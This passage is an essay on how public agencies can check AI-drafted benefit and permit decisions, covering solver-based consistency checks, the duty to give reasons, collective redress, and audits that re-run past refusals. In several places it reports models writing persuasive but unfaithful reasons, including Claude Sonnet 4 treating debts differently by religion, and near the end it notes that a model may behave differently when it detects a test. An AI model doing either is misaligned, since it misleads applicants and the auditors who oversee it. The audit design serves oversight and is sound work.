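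Software can also check an explanation that an agency has already written. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) tried this on CalFresh, California's food-aid programme, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*. They took 50 cases from the state's published appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status.

A language model, OpenAI's o1, translated the state's regulations into logical statements, such as "if gross income is above the limit, the applicant is not eligible", and did the same with the county's explanation. The researchers added the facts of the case and gave everything to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together.

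In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, for a total of $2,678.41, which was above the $2,082 limit. The solver found the explanation consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the explanation the same, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

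They did the same with all 50 cases, which gave 100 tests, and the solver was right in about 98 percent of them. Its only errors were in the student cases. It was less accurate at identifying the rule involved, scoring from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and irrelevant rules.

The result is good, but the test was easy because the contradictions were artificial. Few counties would approve someone for earning too much. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also used only cases that depended on a single rule, so they didn't test whether the system detects a missing ground. As designed, it probably wouldn't, since a letter refusing the housing family because of its assets is consistent with the law, and the solver would accept it.

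The system can't detect a false fact either. If a county had recorded twice the man's real income, its explanation would still follow from the recorded figure. The same model also translates both the law and the explanation, so it might misread a phrase the same way in both and hide a real conflict between them.

For the man in San Diego, the explanation was useful as well as valid. He said at his hearing that his unemployment benefits might end that month, and his wages alone were well under the limit. According to the hearing decision, he could reapply at any time.

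### Computing complete reasons

A benefits agency that decides by coded rules doesn't need a language model to find the grounds for a refusal. Its program can test every rule instead of stopping at the first one the claimant fails, list all the grounds, and search for the smallest set of changes that would lead to approval. A lender can't produce reason codes this neatly when its model combines hundreds of inputs.

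A language model can then put the result into plain words. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which rules decide, a model phrases the answer, and another program checks that the reply uses the rules' decision word. That check would not have caught the housing letter, which correctly said that the agency had denied the application. The program should also check that the letter mentions every ground for denial, and rerun the rules with the changes the letter advises. When the readers and wording are predictable, *Hybrid AI Patterns* recommends fixed templates instead of a model, which would also simplify the check.

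The main objection to listing every ground is that people may not read a long letter. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Guide to Improving Notices of Adverse Action (NOAAs)* (2014) advises agencies to give one clear main message and warns against too much detail. But its example of a bad notice lists every possible reason for a denial and marks the one that applies. A letter to the housing family could avoid that by opening with "Two things prevent us from approving your application" and naming only those two. The guide also recommends that notices emphasise what people can do next, which requires the agency to know what would work.

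Leaving out a ground for denial can harm a household that faces a deadline. Connecticut tells its staff that a food-aid denial must include the reason and the steps the household must take within 30 days to reactivate its application. If there are two grounds and the notice gives the steps for only one, the household could use up the 30 days without addressing the other.

Software can check every letter this way, so applicants don't have to depend on being in a sample, as veterans do when the Board reviews its drafts. But the check relies on the coded rules, and a mistake in them would affect every applicant they applied to. Some rules require judgement. A home doesn't count against a family if living there would be a hardship, for instance because it is too far from work or school. The program can record that an official found no hardship, but the official still has to explain why.

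## Proposals to supplement or replace a reason for every decision

Software that decides cases by coded rules can list every ground for a refusal, but scoring models, classifiers and language models cannot. Legal scholars disagree about what the duty to give reasons should require of offices that use these models. Their answers range from keeping the duty unchanged to replacing part of it with tests of the whole system.

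### The same duty for people and machines

The simplest answer is to keep the existing duty to give reasons. In Denmark, a parent who cares for a seriously ill child at home can claim compensation for lost earnings. Suppose the municipality refuses because it doesn't consider the illness serious enough. The parent needs to know which illness it assessed, what the statute requires and why the illness falls short, so that she can ask a doctor for better evidence or appeal. She needs this information whether an official or a language model wrote the first draft of the decision.

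Much European law already requires roughly this. German authorities must give the main factual and legal grounds for a written decision, and British law tends to require fuller reasons for decisions with more serious effects. Danish law also requires the explanation to be truthful. These duties apply whether an authority uses a spreadsheet or a neural network, so nobody has to argue about whether a tool counts as AI. The authority also remains responsible for the decision, however it was produced.

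An office could check that its software meets the human standard by having an official and the software each draft a decision in the same case. A senior official would choose the better draft, without knowing which one the software wrote, and finalise it.

But an official comparing drafts would choose the more convincing one, and a language model can write a convincing letter about a decision it reached on other grounds. Claude Sonnet 4 did this when it treated identical debts as disqualifying or harmless depending on the applicant's religion. Comparing drafts can't detect that. A model's bias also reaches further than an official's, because it affects every case in the country rather than only those she handles.

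Denmark already requires offices to be truthful in their letters, so an office that tests whether its letters are true is enforcing an existing duty. Even people who want no new law can support such tests without contradicting themselves.

### Reasons that an official adopts

Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, imagines a building authority whose language model reads an application and drafts the whole decision. Pesch thinks sending out the draft without meaningful human involvement breaches the duty to give reasons, because the text doesn't reveal what determined the model's output. If an official checks the draft thoroughly and agrees with it, the reasons become the official's own, even if the wording doesn't change. The official can then defend a refusal on the ground that the house would stand too close to the boundary, since using the model only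 got the letter out sooner.

This is a good argument for drafts over risk scores, because an official can check each sentence of a draft against the file and the law. But Pesch goes too far when she writes that a model's stated reasons always differ from the actual reasons for its output. The experiment with financial advisers suggests that stated reasons are often partly right, though not reliably enough for an authority to send them out unchecked.

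Pesch admits that officials will be tempted to sign convincing drafts without scrutiny, and that it will be hard to tell when they have. She discusses one remedy, a system that sometimes inserts errors and warns officials that it does so. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests monitoring how quickly officials approve drafts and how often they override the model. An official who never overrides the model may be careless or may be getting good drafts, and planted errors would help distinguish the two.

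Even a careful official who checks a model's finished refusal starts from the model's conclusion. Liu found that judges became more biased when someone else wrote their reasons, and checking a refusal seems closer to that than to weighing both sides first. The authority could ask the model for the best case for granting the permit and the best case for refusing it, then let the official decide. This would save less time but preserve more of Pasquale's duty to think.

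### Duties that apply to the whole system

Pesch's conditions still protect people one decision at a time. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argued that automation was making such protections ineffective, partly because hearing officers tend to presume that computers are infallible. She proposed replacing some of these protections with a form of quality control.

In *The New Due Process*, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer develop a similar idea for American civil courts. In most cases there, a bank, debt buyer, landlord or government agency, nearly always with a lawyer, now faces a person without one. The Los Angeles County Superior Court receives 30,000 requests a year for default judgments, which are judgments against people who never responded to the claim. California law requires debt collectors to file proof of the debt, but judges often fail to check it properly. Trained staff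 now review the filings with checklists, and in 2026 the court began introducing an AI tool to do the same. These checks can protect people who never object to a claim, including those who never open the letter about it.

Marcus and colleagues also discuss *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), in which a father who was behind on child support went to jail for twelve months. At his hearing, the judge asked whether he had anything to say, but nobody had told him that the outcome depended on whether he could afford to pay. The Supreme Court found the procedure inadequate and named several safeguards, including notice that ability to pay was the critical issue and a form to collect information about his finances. An honest statement of reasons after the hearing would have reached him when he was already in jail, so for recourse it can be more useful to tell people beforehand what the decision will depend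 on.

But quality control doesn't give people a chance to be heard. A structured form helps a court find the relevant facts, but it leaves a tenant less freedom to tell her story. Marcus and colleagues would therefore keep the hearing, with more active judges and better monitoring. That makes sense for an eviction, but a platform that restricts millions of posts a day can't hold a hearing for each one.

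Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, proposes a substitute for cases where explaining every decision isn't feasible. An organisation would publish stable, plain-language principles covering what its system is meant to do, what it won't do and which factors matter. It would keep a public log of changes and write short letters giving reasons for decisions with serious consequences. People could also ask for an impartial second look within a published time limit.

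Published principles could restore some of the commitment that Schauer saw in giving reasons. If a lender publicly states that it never considers an applicant's postcode, everyone it refuses can hold it to that statement, provided someone can test whether it is true.

Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation publishes rules that don't constrain it. The danger is serious because legal form alone can lead people to accept rules. He cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China, where respondents saw policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate when they had legal form, despite the lack of guaranteed rights or independent courts. The German participants who preferred refusals that mentioned "applicable regulations" reacted similarly. Abiri also wants organisations to publish the outcomes of appeals and the rule changes that followed, which would be better evidence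 that the rules constrain them than public approval is.

### Correcting everyone's decision at once

One fault in a program can harm thousands of people. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government demanded repayments from benefit claimants after software averaged their annual income across the year, although many had earned it in only part of the year. The demands would have been just as wrong if the letters had explained this calculation clearly.

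Suppose a benefits model mistakes part-time wages for full-time ones and wrongly refuses 8,000 people. If 3 percent of them appeal and all of those appeals succeed, 240 people get their benefits and 7,760 don't. If everyone appeals, the tribunal may take years to hear the cases.

A duty of *collective redress* would require the office to correct the error for everyone once it had good reason to believe there was one. It would have to stop using the faulty system, search its records for other part-time workers and correct their decisions without waiting for claims. It would also have to warn other offices that had received its results, because a false fraud flag in one database can lead another office to refuse a benefit.

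A stricter version of this proposal would also require offices to get a licence from an independent authority before using such software. An office and its supplier both have an interest in playing down the risks, so their own assessment isn't enough. But licensing would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones. Some faults also appear only in use, so the duty of redress would still be necessary.

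Stopping a system that pays benefits could do more harm than the original fault. Caputo argues that cancelling every decision could leave millions of people, including many whom the flaw did not affect, with unresolved cases while the agency started again. He would often let existing decisions stand while the agency repairs the system, but he accepts that courts may have to cancel them if eligible people were systematically refused. The office could also limit redress to people whom the error harmed, so that nobody lost an award because someone else complained.

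### Whether AI could be easier to examine than officials

Caputo thinks AI could make government easier to oversee. An official who refuses a disability claim may not know what influenced her, and nobody can inspect her thoughts. Courts therefore ask agencies for documents, and agencies learn to write documents that will pass review. This form of oversight is indirect and slow. One US agency took three years to revise a single number in an air-quality standard, in a process that involved 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

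Auditors can run a model as many times as they like, and a second program could check every decision instead of a sample. Caputo would require each agency to keep a "Model and System Dossier" for any AI system it relies on for decisions or rules. The dossier would record the system's purpose, data, error rates for different groups, and every change to the system. It would also describe the kinds of explanation the system produces and their known limitations. If an update significantly changed who gets approved or which factors matter, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effects.

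Under one proposal, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had passed an independent audit, though a claimant could still win by proving a specific flaw. This would encourage agencies to test their systems, but also to choose easy tests, much as the Board of Veterans' Appeals used a forgiving definition of error. Caputo wants outside auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to check agencies' work. GAO exposed many of the Board's problems but couldn't make the Board fix them.

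Caputo also hopes that researchers will eventually be able to read a model's reasons from its internal activity, though he accepts that current methods give limited insight into large models. Auditors can already learn a good deal without these methods by rerunning past decisions.

### Re-running 2,000 refusals

Caputo suggests checking an explanation by testing whether the factors it cites affect the system's behaviour in similar cases. An office can do this routinely if it stores the full input, the instructions, the model version and settings, the decision and the stated reason. An auditor can then pick past refusals at random, change the fact cited in each refusal letter and record how often the decision changes.

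Suppose a housing agency uses a language model to decide applications for emergency rent grants, and the model refuses 100,000 in a year. The auditor draws 2,000 of these refusals and first runs each one again unchanged. The model now approves 100 of them. This 5 percent rate measures the model's randomness. It is worrying in itself, because it suggests that rerunning all the year's refusals would turn about 5,000 of them into approvals. Pesch warns that such inconsistency could violate the principle of equal treatment.

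The auditor next changes the cited fact in the applicant's favour, such as by lowering an income cited as too high. This time the model approves 1,300 applications. She would have expected about 100 if the cited facts had never mattered.

The letters in the other 700 cases aren't necessarily false, because some applicants may have failed on more than one ground. To check, the auditor keeps the cited fact in each case and makes everything else favourable. The model still refuses 450 of these applicants, so the cited fact was enough by itself to refuse them, although their letters left out another obstacle.

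| Reason in the letter | Refusals | Approved when the cited fact changes | Still refused, but the cited fact is enough by itself | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income too high | 900 | 765 | 120 | 15 |
| Rent arrears too small | 500 | 400 | 80 | 20 |
| Hardship not shown | 600 | 135 | 250 | 215 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,300 | 450 | 250 |

The letters about income and arrears do well on both tests. But 36 percent of those about hardship fail both, perhaps because the model uses "hardship not shown" as a catch-all when something else has counted against the applicant. Someone should read those 215 files. In the whole sample, 12.5 percent fail both tests, which implies between 11,000 and 14,000 doubtful letters a year.

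The agency can also find the roughly 30,000 people whose letters cited hardship, because it kept the inputs. If the auditor discovers a fault, the agency can correct the model, rerun all their applications and have officials review the refusals that change. Without the stored inputs, redress for the whole group would depend on those people coming forward.

### What re-running can miss

A reason that fails both tests may still be true. Suppose an applicant falls slightly short on five factors, and the model refuses her because of the total. Improving one factor wouldn't get her approved, and one weak factor alone wouldn't have led to a refusal, but all five contributed. The auditor could change two facts at a time, but even an application with only ten facts has 45 pairs.

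Some decisions also change by chance. If this happens in 5 percent of the cases that the cited fact didn't affect, about 37 of the 1,300 approvals are due to chance, so the auditor should ideally repeat each run.

Correlated facts cause a more difficult problem. Suppose the auditor lowers a surgeon's stated income to €900 a month but leaves her job and working hours unchanged. The model may treat the figure as an error and refuse her again, which would make it seem that her income hadn't affected the original decision when it had. The auditor could also change the job and hours, but then couldn't tell which of the three changed the decision.

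Hardship is even harder to alter, because someone has to write a more persuasive account of the applicant's situation. Some of the 215 failures might come from unconvincing rewrites rather than false reasons. Having two people independently rewrite the same applications would show how much the result depends on the writer.

An auditor who changes only the cited facts will also miss hidden influences. If a model applied a stricter income limit to applicants with foreign names, lowering the income would still produce an approval, and the letter would pass the audit. Pesch gives the example of a building application that a model approves under a German name and refuses under an Arabic one. The auditor should therefore also change some sensitive details that the letters never mention, including the applicant's name.

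The model may have changed since the decision. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, running old applications through its successor tests a different system. The agency could audit every month and require the supplier to keep each version available for as long as applicants can appeal. Before an update, the agency could run both versions on the same applications and see which applicants' results change. This would also show whether the update is big enough to require notice under Caputo's proposal.

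### Cost, privacy and gaming

The audit in the example costs more in staff time than in computing. It needs 4,700 runs, or 23,500 if the auditor repeats each one five times. At an assumed ten cents a run, 23,500 runs would cost $2,350. If the auditor needs five minutes to prepare each of the 2,700 altered applications and an hour to read each of the 250 that fail both tests, the audit takes 475 hours, or about twelve weeks of one person's work.

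That would be far too much work for a single rent grant, but spread over some 12,500 doubtful letters, it comes to a little over two minutes each. Citron made a related point about the test American courts use to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost. She thought it poorly suited to comparing the high fixed cost of working out a computer system's logic with the benefit of correcting its errors, which grows with the number of cases. An agency with a million refusals could run this audit with the same amount of work, but a small town with 300 would probably need to share an auditor with its neighbours. Caputo accepts that his proposal fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems.

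Stored applications are a privacy risk because they can contain medical notes and details about children. But an agency normally has to keep them while the applicant can still appeal, so the audit mainly adds technical records, such as the model version. The agency should delete the applications and the technical records on the same schedule. It should also keep the applications out of training data, since Pesch warns that a model can memorise personal details and reproduce them in a decision about someone else. Removing names would protect applicants further, but the auditor could then no longer detect whether names affected the outcome. The agency would do better to keep the names and run the audit inside its own systems.

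Suppliers may object that an audit exposes trade secrets. Caputo would let courts and claimants' experts see confidential material under an order not to share it. He argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't decide people's rights.

An agency could try to game the audit by telling its model to cite only facts that reliably pass, such as income. The auditor can help expose this by changing details that the letters don't mention. The agency could also hand over a better-behaved model than the one it used. Rerunning past cases unchanged helps detect this, because a model that reverses 30 percent of the refusals, when the usual rate is 5 percent, is probably not the one that made them. A substitute that closely copied the old decisions could still go undetected, so the auditor should obtain the stored version directly from the supplier.

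A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. This would not affect the original decisions, because the auditor chose them after the model had made them, but the model could still detect the altered copies if they look artificial.
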